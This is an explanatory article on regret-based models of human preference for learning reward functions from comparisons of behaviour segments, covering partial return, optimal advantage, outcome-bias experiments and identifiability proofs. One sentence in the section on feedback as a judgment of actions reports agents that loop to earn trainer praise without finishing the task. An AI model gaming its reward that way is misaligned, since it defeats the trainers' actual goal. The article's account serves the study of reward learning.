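# Regret-based models of human preference: comparisons as judgments of decision quality

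## Learning from comparisons of short stretches of behaviour

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods teach a computer agent a task by asking people which of two pieces of behaviour is better. The labeller usually watches two short clips of a simulated robot, a game or a vehicle and picks one. A learning system then infers the goal behind many such choices. To do this, it needs a preference model, which is a formula for the probability that a labeller prefers one clip to the other, given what counts as success in the task. Most systems use a formula that adds up the rewards within each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes the regret preference model, in which labellers tend to favour the clip that departs less from the best possible behaviour.

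### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a Markov decision process, which a small grid world can illustrate. The agent's state is the cell it occupies. At each time step it takes an action, which is a move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. A transition consists of the state, the action and the next state. In the grid, the current state and action determine the next state. In other tasks the next state is partly random, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state.

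One cell is the goal. When the agent reaches it, the agent enters an absorbing state and receives no further reward. The reward function assigns a number to every transition. In this grid, each step has a reward of −1, including the step that reaches the goal. The return is the total reward from a given moment onwards. Many tasks also have a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, so that distant rewards count for less. This grid has no discounting (γ = 1).

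A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value at a state, V(s), is the return to expect from following it from there, and Q(s,a) is the return to expect from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state, and an asterisk marks its values: V\*(s) and Q\*(s,a). In a cell three steps from the goal, V\* is −3. (With γ = 0.9 it would be −2.71.) The optimal advantage of an action is the difference between the two quantities:

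A\*(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s)

It is zero for an optimal action and negative for a worse one. For the cell three steps from the goal the figures are these:

| Move | Steps to the goal afterwards | Reward | Q\* | A\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 2 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Into a wall | 3 | −1 | −4 | −1 |
| Away from the goal | 4 | −1 | −5 | −2 |

The reward column is constant because a step away from the goal receives the same immediate reward as a step towards it. The step away is worse because it adds more steps later, and the advantage includes their effect.

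### Fitting a reward function to comparisons

The reward function is obvious in the grid, but it rarely is for a robot or a car. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, count designing a reward function among the main obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real problems. Comparisons offer a way to avoid this step. *PrefO2O*, a robot-learning paper of October 2026, notes that comparisons are often easier to give than demonstrations, because the labeller only has to judge which of two behaviours is better, not show the right action at every moment.

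Short clips also save labellers time. Assmus and colleagues give the example of driving, where nobody could sensibly compare two hours-long recordings. They add that many comparisons of short clips give more information than a few comparisons of long ones with the same total length.

Each clip is a segment, a sequence of states and actions with no reward information. The two segments in a pair normally have the same length but can start in different states. The labeller's answer is recorded as a pair of numbers (μ₁, μ₂): (1, 0) if the labeller prefers the first segment, (0, 1) if they prefer the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie.

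To connect answers to rewards, suppose that every segment σ has a score f(σ), higher for better segments. The standard choice rule makes the probability of preferring σ₁ to σ₂ equal to

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp f(σ₁) / [exp f(σ₁) + exp f(σ₂)]

Dividing top and bottom by exp f(σ₁) turns this into 1 / (1 + exp[f(σ₂) − f(σ₁)]), the logistic function of f(σ₁) − f(σ₂), so the probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. Mistakes are therefore possible under this rule, and most likely when the scores are close. The rule is called the Bradley-Terry model in statistics, the Boltzmann distribution in much of machine learning, and the Luce-Shepard choice rule in economics and psychology. Some versions divide the scores by a temperature, which makes answers more random when it is high and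 nearly certain when it is low. Multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect, so most authors leave the temperature out.

Training then looks for the reward function under which the labeller's actual answers are most probable. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the pairs in the data:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) + μ₂ log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁)]

If the formula gives a segment a probability of 0.88 and the labeller chose that segment, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If the labeller chose the other segment, the pair adds 2.13. A formula that always gives 0.5 scores 0.69 per pair, which is a useful baseline for judging whether a preference model has any predictive power. The system starts with an arbitrary reward function, usually a neural network or a weighted sum of features, computes the loss, adjusts the parameters to lower it, and repeats. An ordinary reinforcement-learning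 algorithm then finds a policy that does well under the learned rewards.

The loss does not determine f, however, and Knox and colleagues call it under-specified until someone chooses a preference model. The choice matters in the grid when a labeller compares two segments of two steps each, one heading straight for the goal and the other straight away from it, and picks the first. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar pair. If f is the sum of rewards, both segments score −2, the probability is 0.5 and the pair adds 0.69 to the loss, even with the true reward function. Training on that answer will push the learned rewards away from the true ones, raising those for steps towards the goal above those for steps away. If f is instead the sum of optimal advantages, the scores are 0 and −4, the probability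 is 0.98 and the loss is only 0.02. The true reward function already explains the answer, so training on this pair would change it little.

The usual choice for f is the segment's partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. The probability of preferring σ₁ is then the logistic function of its partial return minus that of σ₂. (With discounting, a reward t steps into the segment is multiplied by γ to the power t.) Knox and colleagues credit Christiano and colleagues with popularising this approach in 2017, and in August 2026 Assmus and colleagues still found it in most of the literature. *PrefMoE* (2026) and *PrefO2O* both use summed rewards with the Bradley-Terry rule. Partial return is appealing partly because it requires only the learned rewards for the transitions in the segment, whereas a score built on V\* requires solving the whole task, at least approximately, every time the learned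 rewards change. In language-model training, a segment is often a single transition, made up of a prompt and the complete response to it, so its partial return is a single reward. However, partial return leaves out how promising the situation is at the start and end of the segment.

### Three meanings of regret

Economists and decision theorists use "regret" for a feeling. *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* describes a person who makes a risky choice and then learns that another option would have turned out better. The person feels a sense of loss, which some people will give up money to avoid. The paper explores whether this could explain why people depart from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, when utility is calculated from money alone.

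In online learning, a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm makes predictions one after another and learns from each result, regret accumulates over rounds. Orabona (2019) introduces it in *Online Learning* with a guessing game. In each round, an opponent secretly picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the squared error is added to the player's total. Regret is this total minus the total from repeating the best single guess every round. Suppose the numbers are 1 and then 0, and the player guesses 0.5 and then 1. The player's total is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Guessing 0.5 both times would have given a total of 0.5, so the regret is 0.75. An algorithm does well if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

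In the regret preference model, a segment's regret is the total amount by which its actions fall short of optimal ones (the negated sum of their optimal advantages). The two-step walk away from the goal has a regret of 4. This regret doesn't depend on anyone's feelings, and it measures one stretch of behaviour, whatever the learning algorithm's record so far. The standard of comparison is stricter than in the guessing game because it is the best action in every state along the way, not one fixed choice for all rounds. When chance affects the outcome, this regret can differ from the economists' kind. A person who takes a good bet and loses may well feel regret, but the decision to bet was optimal and has a regret of zero.

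Orabona traces the concept of regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 considered how far an action's utility in a given state falls below that of the best action available there. This difference is close in form to V\* minus Q\*, although Savage's "state" was an unknown condition of the world, not a position that an agent moves through. Savage called the difference "loss". He disliked the term "regret" because it seemed to him "charged with emotion" and likely to suggest that the loss always becomes known. John Milnor seems to have introduced that term, also in 1951.

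### Feedback as a judgment of actions

The idea that feedback can concern the quality of a decision, separately from its results, is older than the 2022 model. Chess annotators have long marked moves on a scale from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, and used other symbols to show which side has the better position. A player can find the only move that avoids immediate defeat and still be in a poor position, or miss a forced win and still be ahead.

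By 2012 researchers had developed a form of preference-based reinforcement learning that used statements such as "in this state, action a is better than action b". In their experiments, a simulator generated these comparisons by trying each action several times, following the agent's current policy from there, and comparing the results. Even two bad actions could be compared, because neither had to be the best. The simulator therefore ranked the two actions by their Q-values under the current policy. Since both actions started from the same state, subtracting that state's value from each Q-value would not have changed the order, so ranking by advantage would have given the same result. The two rankings can differ when the behaviours being compared start in different states, as segments often do.

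Work with human trainers arrived at advantages by another route. When an algorithm treats a trainer's praise as reward to maximise, the agent can fall into loops that earn praise over and over without finishing the task. Several researchers therefore took praise and scolding as comments on behaviour. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, accepted this and argued that the comments also depend on what the learner has been doing up to that point. Their proposed model of feedback is the advantage under the learner's current policy π:

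A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)

Unlike the optimal advantage, the advantage under the learner's current policy can be positive. Suppose three actions have Q-values of −3, −5 and −7. If the learner almost always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +2 and deserves praise. Its advantage drops to about −2, and it deserves criticism, once the learner almost always takes the best action. The best action's own advantage shrinks towards zero as the learner adopts it, and so does the praise it deserves, which matches reports that trainers give less feedback as training goes on.

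Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), changes the policy directly, making an action more likely after praise and less likely after scolding. If the trainer's feedback equals A^π, the update is a standard policy-gradient step, and MacGlashan and colleagues show that it converges to a local optimum. However, in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally under several kinds of feedback, including advantage feedback, and proved convergence for a modified, episodic version. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. One of the researchers did the training, so the demonstration shows what a skilled trainer can do with COACH but little about how most people would use it. *Deep Reinforcement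 Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method to learning from raw pixels in Minecraft.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people give feedback of this kind by asking online participants to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow cell as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. Participants learned beforehand that their dog was "bad" (it walked straight through the green), "alright" (it avoided the green by a detour) or "good" (it took the shortest permitted route). The dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the feedback participants gave for its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50.

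| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback | Sign of A^π for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | zero |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | negative |

Participants praised the same step when the dog had behaved badly before and disapproved of it otherwise. This is strong evidence against any model in which feedback ignores the learner's history, but weaker evidence for A^π in particular. A dog that had always taken the detour had an advantage of zero, because its behaviour had not changed, yet participants disapproved of it at least as strongly as of the dog that had got worse. The optimal advantage fits those two groups better, since the detour is worse than the best route whatever the dog did before, but it cannot explain the praise for dogs that had behaved badly before.

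## The regret preference model of 2022

Knox and colleagues first define regret for tasks that involve no chance, then adjust the definition so that luck doesn't affect regret.

### Regret in a task without chance

Consider one transition, from state s₀ to state s₁, with reward r₀. Before the step, the most the agent can still collect is V\*(s₀). After it, the agent has r₀ in hand and can collect at most V\*(s₁) more. The deterministic regret of the step is the drop in this total:

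regret_d = V\*(s₀) − [r₀ + V\*(s₁)]

An optimal action leaves the total unchanged, so its regret is zero. Any other action has positive regret. Regret cannot be negative, because V\*(s₀) is the most the agent could collect.

The deterministic regret of a segment is the sum over its transitions. For two transitions this is

[V\*(s₀) − r₀ − V\*(s₁)] + [V\*(s₁) − r₁ − V\*(s₂)] = V\*(s₀) − (r₀ + r₁) − V\*(s₂)

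The middle state's value appears once with a minus sign, as the value after the first step, and once with a plus sign, as the value before the next. The two cancel. In a longer segment all the intermediate values cancel in the same way, which leaves three terms:

regret_d(σ) = V\*(start state) − partial return − V\*(end state)

Partial return is therefore one component of deterministic regret, and the other two terms describe how good the agent's position was before and after. The two-step walks in the grid world show the effect of these two terms. Both walks start three steps from the goal, but one goes towards it and the other goes away from it.

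| Segment | V\* at start | Partial return | V\* at end | Deterministic regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the goal | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Straight away from the goal | −3 | −2 | −5 | 4 |

Lower regret is better, so the score f in the logistic choice rule is the negated regret. This gives the direct walk the same probability as before, about 0.98, compared with 0.5 under partial return. Knox and colleagues point out that the two models will also make different predictions in chess, Go and football. The reward in these games stays constant until the end, so a brilliant move and a blunder in the middle of a game have the same partial return.

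Their other example is a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In one segment, the car starts out safe and ends up about to crash into the wall. In the other, it starts out likely to crash and escapes with a scrape. Suppose that a crash has a reward of −100, a scrape has a reward of −5, and everything else has a reward of 0. Suppose also that the crash is unavoidable by the end of the first segment, and that the scrape was the best the driver could manage in the second.

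| Segment | V\* at start | Partial return | V\* at end | Deterministic regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, then about to crash | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| In danger, then safe after a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The partial return model predicts a 0.99 probability that the first segment is preferred, because the clip stops before the crash. The regret model predicts with near certainty that the second is preferred.

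Knox and colleagues explain that the escape greatly improves the car's state value. But in a task without chance, the improvement in V\* during an optimal segment can be no larger than the penalty the agent incurs along the way, which here is 5. V\* is the value under perfect driving from the start state onwards, so it already includes the escape. Nearly all the difference between the two segments comes from the driver who headed for the wall. A labeller impressed by the escape itself is probably imagining a less than perfect driver.

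The two models agree in the common situation where nothing happens by chance, both segments start in the same state and both finish the task. The start values are then equal and the end values are zero, so only the partial returns differ. For example, a three-step route and a five-step route from the same cell to the goal have partial returns of −3 and −5 and regrets of 0 and 2. Both models give the shorter route a probability of 0.88. To make the lengths equal, the shorter segment can include two more time steps in the absorbing state, with no reward. More generally, the models agree whenever the value of the agent's position changes by the same amount in both segments.

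### Taking luck out of the formula

When outcomes depend on chance, an optimal segment can have nonzero deterministic regret. Suppose a task has a single decision, in which the agent can take a certain reward of 2 or a gamble that pays 3 with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is optimal because its expected reward is 2.4, so V\* is 2.4. If the agent gambles and loses, deterministic regret is 2.4 − 0 = 2.4. If it takes the certain reward, which is the worse decision, deterministic regret is only 2.4 − 2 = 0.4. If it gambles and wins, deterministic regret is 2.4 − 3 = −0.6, as if the agent had done better than optimal.

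To repair this, Knox and colleagues isolate the part of the result that is due to luck. It is the difference between what the transition actually brought and what the agent could expect from the action:

luck = [r_t + V\*(s_{t+1})] − Q\*(s_t, a_t)

Adding this to deterministic regret, once for every transition, removes the actual reward and the actual next state from the formula:

V\*(s_t) − [r_t + V\*(s_{t+1})] + [r_t + V\*(s_{t+1})] − Q\*(s_t, a_t) = V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t)

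The right-hand side is the negated optimal advantage, −A\*(s_t, a_t). The regret of a whole segment is the sum of these terms:

regret(σ) = Σ [V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t)] = −Σ A\*(s_t, a_t)

In the gambling task, the correction gives the gamble a regret of zero whether it wins or loses.

| What the segment shows | Deterministic regret | Luck | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain reward of 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
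| Gamble, won | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Gamble, lost | 2.4 | −2.4 | 0 |

Luck averages to zero over many repetitions of the same action, so the average deterministic regret of an action equals its regret. In a deterministic environment, luck is always zero and the two quantities are the same. But the intermediate values do not cancel in regret as they do in deterministic regret, so computing a segment's regret requires V\* and Q\* at every step, while deterministic regret requires V\* only at the first and last states.

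The regret preference model puts this quantity into the logistic choice rule:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))

The order of the segments is reversed on the right because a lower regret makes a segment more attractive.

Some of the same researchers later flipped the sign of deterministic regret and called it "change-in-expected-return" (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*). They treat it as a separate preference model because it favours the segment with the better result, whereas regret favours the one with the better decisions. They illustrate the difference with a delivery vehicle that can enter a tunnel and come out at random from one of several others. If there is a sheep at the exit, the vehicle loses 50 and the task ends.

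### Discounting

With a discount factor γ, each term in the sum gets the usual weight:

regret(σ) = −Σ γ^t A\*(s_t, a_t)

V\* and Q\* are now discounted values too. Without chance, the intermediate values still cancel. For a segment of n transitions, this leaves

regret_d(σ) = V\*(start state) − discounted partial return − γ^n V\*(end state)

Discounting lowers regret because it gives less weight to the future reward lost through a mistake and to mistakes made later in the segment. With γ = 0.9, the two-step walk away from the goal has a regret of 2.51, down from 4. The first step contributes 1.39 and the second contributes 1.25 × 0.9 = 1.12. The probability that a labeller prefers the direct walk falls from 0.98 to 0.92.

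Knox and colleagues suspect that learning works best with the discount factor γ that the labeller used, but nobody can observe it. Research in psychology and economics has also found that people do not usually discount by a constant factor per time step. Knox and colleagues are therefore sceptical of fixing γ below 1 when learning from human comparisons, but they present their advice on discounting as speculative.

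### Two related formulas

A labeller might judge a segment by its rewards and by the situation it leads to, but forget to allow for the situation it started from. Knox and colleagues call the corresponding score expected return:

f(σ) = partial return + V\*(end state)

Their appendix has a minus sign before the right-hand side, which appears to be a slip. A higher f makes a segment more likely to win the comparison, so with the minus sign, labellers would tend to choose the segment with the worse prospects. A minus sign would suit a quantity like regret, where lower is better.

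When both segments start in the same state, expected return and deterministic regret lead to the same probabilities, because the start value cancels. They can disagree sharply when the starts differ. For example, suppose one segment is a two-step walk towards the goal from ten steps away, and the other is a two-step walk away from the goal from three steps away. The expected returns are −2 − 8 = −10 and −2 − 5 = −7, so a labeller who uses expected return prefers the walk in the wrong direction with a probability of 0.95. That walk has the higher expected return only because it happened to start closer to the goal. The regrets are 0 and 4, as before, and the regret model gives the walk in the right direction a probability of 0.98.

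The logistic-linear model is a more general formula that gives each of the three quantities its own weight:

f(σ) = w₁ V\*(start state) + w₂ (partial return) + w₃ V\*(end state)

Particular weights turn it into the simpler models:

| Model | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Deterministic regret, negated | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying all three weights by the same positive number only changes how random the answers are. Researchers who know the true reward function can fit the weights to real answers and see which of the simpler models the fitted weights are closest to. The formula has no Q\* term, so it does not include regret as defined for tasks with random outcomes.

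### What the model assumes about labellers

Knox and colleagues list three assumptions. The first is that people's errors follow the logistic rule, which the regret model shares with partial return. With a gap of 10 between the scores, a labeller who follows this rule would pick the worse segment only about once in 22,000 comparisons. Real people sometimes press the wrong key or stop paying attention, however obvious the answer. One wrong key press on such a pair adds 10 to the loss, enough to distort the learned rewards. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this in 2017 by assuming that 10% of answers are random, which changes the probability to

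P′ = 0.9 P + 0.05

The same wrong key press then adds only 3. Knox and colleagues consider versions of their formulas with this extra term but leave it out of the main model. Regret is a way of scoring segments, and rules other than the logistic rule can also turn those scores into choices.

The model also assumes that labellers can tell optimal behaviour from suboptimal behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues compare this to imitation learning, where an agent copies human demonstrations and many algorithms assume that the demonstrations are optimal or nearly so. They acknowledge that it will be less true where the labeller has less expertise. In the grid, anyone can see which way the goal lies. In a game of Go, a beginner may have no idea which of two moves is better, let alone by how much. (Later work replaces V\* and Q\* with the labeller's own, possibly mistaken, beliefs.)

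Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found signs that judging by regret is hard even for people who know the rewards. They taught participants to calculate either regret or partial return in a grid-world delivery task, then asked for preferences in the same task. Both kinds of training moved people's answers towards the model they had learned. When the researchers repeated the experiment but asked for preferences in a different grid world, with a spaceship and new rewards, training in partial return still had an effect, while training in regret had none. Participants trained in regret also reported more trouble concentrating and following the model. The researchers suspect fatigue, because these participants had to learn a demanding calculation and then a new task. The result suggests that a short lesson is not a reliable way to get regret-based answers in an unfamiliar task, though it does not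 rule out that people judge decision quality by intuition rather than calculation.

The remaining assumption is that people prefer a good decision with a bad result to a bad decision with a good result, which matters only when chance is involved. For example, a labeller who follows the regret model would not favour a segment in which someone buys a lottery ticket that is worth less on average than it costs and wins the jackpot.

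### Do people separate decisions from results?

Psychologists have studied this question as outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by results that the decision-maker could not have foreseen. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments on it. In one, 40 participants read about a man who could choose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. This is the gambling task described above, in dollars. Participants knew the odds and knew that the man had no other relevant information. They rated the quality of his thinking on a scale from −30 to 30.

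| The man's choice | Result | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| Gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
| Certain $200 | The gamble would have won | 9.3 |
| Certain $200 | The gamble would have lost | 15.1 |

Participants rated the same gamble 14 points higher when it won than when it lost. Risk aversion cannot explain this difference, because the gamble's regret is the same after a win as after a loss, whatever the rewards are. Participants did rate the certain $200 above the gamble, although the gamble was worth $240 on average, but a reward function can reflect that by making $300 less than 1.25 times as valuable as $200. Across the four pairs of options, participants rated the gamble higher when it won in 60% of cases, equally in 28%, and higher when it lost in 12%.

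Another of the experiments set the quality of the decision directly against the result. Participants imagined that a fellow student was choosing a deck of cards on behalf of both of them, with $20 each for a red card. An ordinary deck was half red. A "mystery" deck had an unknown proportion of red cards. In one version, the student drew from the mystery deck first and from the ordinary deck second. This switch makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck is short of red ones, but not after a red card. The student who lost both times had therefore decided better than the student who won both times. Participants' willingness to let the student decide again moved the other way:

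| Result of the two draws | More willing | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wins | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Two losses | 3 | 12 | 14 |

The original experiments were small, and the first had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated one case from that first experiment with 692 people online. In this case, a man with a heart condition has a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Each participant learned of only one result and rated the decision to operate from −3 to 3.

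| Who decided | Operation succeeded | Operation failed |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| The patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

These are large differences, of 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this study as a successful replication and records no others. Aiyer and colleagues note that they tested only one scenario and had no group that rated the decision without knowing the result. Without such a group, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from credit for success and how much from blame for failure.

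People often judge a decision by its result even when they say the result should not count. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, seven of the eight participants who were asked agreed that results should not count, yet their ratings still depended on the results. In the replication, only 44 participants said that they should probably or definitely ignore the result, and they too rated the decision higher after a success (1.71 against 0.96).

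This evidence counts against the assumption that people prefer good decisions to lucky results, but it does not apply exactly to labelling. Participants rated decisions one at a time, while a labeller sees two segments together. Seeing both may make it easier to notice that a won gamble and a lost one were the same decision. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, where the same people rated both versions at different points, they gave equal ratings in 46% of cases, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer.

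Unlike these participants, labellers often don't know the odds. Paying attention to results can then be sensible. Someone who watches a car skid off a bend has good reason to think it was going too fast. Baron and Hershey accept this kind of inference, which is why they told participants the probabilities. A labeller who reasons this way is trying to judge the decision, but the answer will still depend on luck, and regret calculated from the true Q\* will not predict it well.

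### Deterministic regret for labellers who judge by results

Knox and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They suspect that people can judge either decisions or results, and that training and the design of the labelling interface can influence which they judge. They suggest using deterministic regret for people who judge by results, even in tasks that involve chance. The score still includes luck, but it also accounts for the start and end states, which partial return ignores.

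In the gambling task, the two versions of regret make quite different predictions about a labeller who compares the gamble with the certain reward:

| Result of the gamble | Probability of preferring the gamble: regret | Probability of preferring the gamble: deterministic regret |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Lost | 0.60 | 0.12 |

The outcome-bias experiments partly support deterministic regret, which predicts that results affect judgments. However, a substantial minority of paired ratings were equal, as the other version of regret would predict, so a group of labellers is likely to contain a mixture of both kinds of judgment. Neither version explains why participants thought better of the man who took the certain $200 when the gamble would have lost. His reward was the same whether the gamble would have won or lost, and so was his regret under both versions.

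Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried rewording the question that labellers answer to encourage each kind of judgment, but found significant effects only for particular models in particular settings. The human answers that Knox and colleagues collected in 2022 can't be used to distinguish the two versions of regret, because they came from a task without randomness, where the two versions are identical.

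Deterministic regret also makes learning harder, because an optimal segment with bad luck can score worse than a suboptimal one with good luck. The best-scoring segments therefore no longer identify the optimal actions.

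## What regret-based comparisons can identify

If two reward functions always predict the same answers from a labeller, no number of comparisons can show which is right. This does no harm if both lead to the same behaviour, but sometimes one makes it best to finish a task and the other makes it best never to finish. Knox and colleagues proved in 2022 that unlimited comparisons are enough to determine how an agent should behave if labellers follow the regret model, but may not be enough if labellers follow the partial return model.

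### The definition of identifiability

The proof assumes an idealised dataset in which all segments have the same length and every possible pair appears infinitely many times. A simulated labeller answers according to some preference model, using the true reward function and discount factor. The learning system is given the preference model and how the environment works, but not the reward function or discount factor. It searches every possible combination of the two and keeps those with the lowest loss. The preference model is identifiable if, for any task and any segment length, every combination the system keeps has the same set of optimal policies as the true one.

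With this much data, only combinations that predict every probability exactly have the lowest loss. Suppose the labeller picks one segment over another 88% of the time. Predicting 0.88 gives an average loss of 0.37 per answer, while predicting 0.80 gives 0.39 and predicting 0.95 gives 0.40. The true combination matches the labeller's probabilities on every pair, so any other combination with an equally low loss must match them too.

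No real dataset comes close to these conditions. A grid of 100 cells with four moves has 6,400 possible three-step segments and over 20 million pairs of them, and the labeller would have to judge each pair many times. Identifiability therefore sets a limit on what any algorithm could learn from comparisons, but doesn't predict how well an algorithm will do with a few thousand of them.

### Why the regret model is identifiable

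The proof has five steps:

1. The fitted combination of rewards and discount factor gives the same probability as the true one for every pair of segments.
2. These probabilities rank the segments by regret. A probability above 0.5 means that the first segment has the lower regret, and a probability of exactly 0.5 means that the two are equal. The fitted and true combinations therefore rank the segments in the same order.
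3. Regret is never below zero, and it is zero only when every action in the segment is optimal. The segments at the top of the ranking are therefore exactly the optimal ones.
4. An action is optimal in a state exactly when some top-ranked segment includes it there. (An agent that takes an optimal action can always continue with more of them, so every optimal action appears in an optimal segment of any length.)
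5. The optimal policies are those that take only such actions. The two combinations therefore have the same optimal policies.

The argument depends only on which segment the labeller is more likely to choose, so it doesn't require the logistic rule. It holds whether the labeller always picks the better segment or does so only 51% of the time.

The theorem allows undiscounted tasks, but the last step needs an extra condition in them. Suppose that steps in the grid cost nothing and reaching the goal has a reward of 1. V\* is then 1 in every cell, because the agent can always collect the reward later. Every move has an advantage of zero, even a move into a wall, so a labeller who follows the regret model has no preference between any two segments. A reward function that is zero everywhere would produce the same indifference, but wandering forever is optimal under that function and not under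 the true one. A discount factor below 1 or a small cost per step restores the result, because wasting time then has positive regret.

### A gamble and a short cut

Knox and colleagues use a task with a single decision to show that partial return can fail. The agent can choose a safe option with a reward of 0, or gamble at even odds. Losing the gamble gives a reward of −10, and winning gives 11 in one version of the task and 9 in the other. The gamble's average reward is 0.5 in the first version, so the agent should take it, and −0.5 in the second, so the agent should choose the safe option.

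| What the segment shows | Partial return (win = 11) | Regret (win = 11) | Partial return (win = 9) | Regret (win = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, won | 11 | 0 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Safe choice | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble, lost | −10 | 0 | −10 | 0.5 |

A labeller who follows partial return and never makes mistakes prefers a win to the safe choice and the safe choice to a loss. These answers are the same in both versions, so they don't show whether to gamble. A labeller who follows the regret model has no preference between the win and the loss, and ranks both above the safe choice when the win is 11 and below it when the win is 9.

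Deterministic regret has the same weakness as partial return, because it gives the same order in both versions. Its values for a win, the safe choice and a loss are −10.5, 0.5 and 10.5 in the first version, and −9, 0 and 10 in the second.

Economists distinguish between ordinal utility, which only ranks outcomes, and cardinal utility, which also measures how much better one outcome is than another. Decisions about risk require cardinal utility. Knox and colleagues point out that error-free comparisons of outcomes yield only ordinal utility. A labeller who judges the decision to gamble is in effect judging the whole distribution of possible outcomes, and such judgments carry cardinal information.

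Partial return can also fail in deterministic tasks. Suppose an agent can finish a task by a short cut, which takes one step with a reward of −10, or by a longer route, which takes two steps with equal rewards. If each step of the longer route has a reward of −4, that route is better, with a total of −8. If each has a reward of −6, it is worse, with a total of −12. But a labeller who compares single steps by partial return prefers a step of the longer route to the short cut in both cases, because −4 and −6 are both better than −10. Two-step segments would distinguish the two cases. However, Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar task for any fixed segment length, in which the longer route is one step too long to fit into a segment.

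### What mistakes can reveal

Real labellers make mistakes, and under the logistic rule they make them more often when the gap between the scores is smaller. In the gamble, a labeller who follows partial return would wrongly choose the safe segment over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is 11, and once in 8,000 if it is 9. The same labeller would wrongly choose the loss over the safe segment once in 22,000 comparisons. The gamble is worth taking if mistakes about the win are rarer than mistakes about the loss. The difference would be easier to measure with a higher temperature. If the labeller divides all scores by 10, the probability of choosing the win over the safe segment is 0.750 if the win is 11 and 0.711 if it is 9, compared with 0.731 for choosing the safe segment over the loss.

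Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If labellers compare partial returns by the logistic rule, with a known temperature and discount factor, unlimited comparisons determine the exact reward of every transition that can occur. This is a stronger conclusion than Knox and colleagues reach for regret. Without noise, the same comparisons determine much less, because the answers no longer depend on the size of the difference between returns. They may not be enough to find an optimal policy when outcomes are random.

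Skalse and colleagues warn that their result relies very heavily on the exact form of the noise. A labeller who presses the wrong key in 10% of comparisons, whatever the segments, would choose the win over the safe segment 90% of the time whether the win is worth 11 or 9. The learning system must also know the rule that turns scores into probabilities. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proved that the optimal policy can be impossible to determine if this rule is unknown, even when there are only two candidate rules.

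A gamble with longer odds illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that the chance of winning is one in three and that a loss still has a reward of −10, so the gamble is worth taking only if a win is worth more than 20. A win of 22 and the logistic rule with a temperature of 10 give these probabilities:

| Comparison | Probability of choosing the better result |
|---|---|
| Win against safe choice | 0.90 |
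| Safe choice against loss | 0.73 |
| Win against loss | 0.96 |

A labeller for whom a win is worth only 18 could have exactly the same choice probabilities if their mistakes became rare slightly faster as the score gap grew. The gamble is a good choice for the first labeller but a bad one for the second. The regret proof avoids this problem because it only requires that labellers be more likely to choose the lower-regret segment.

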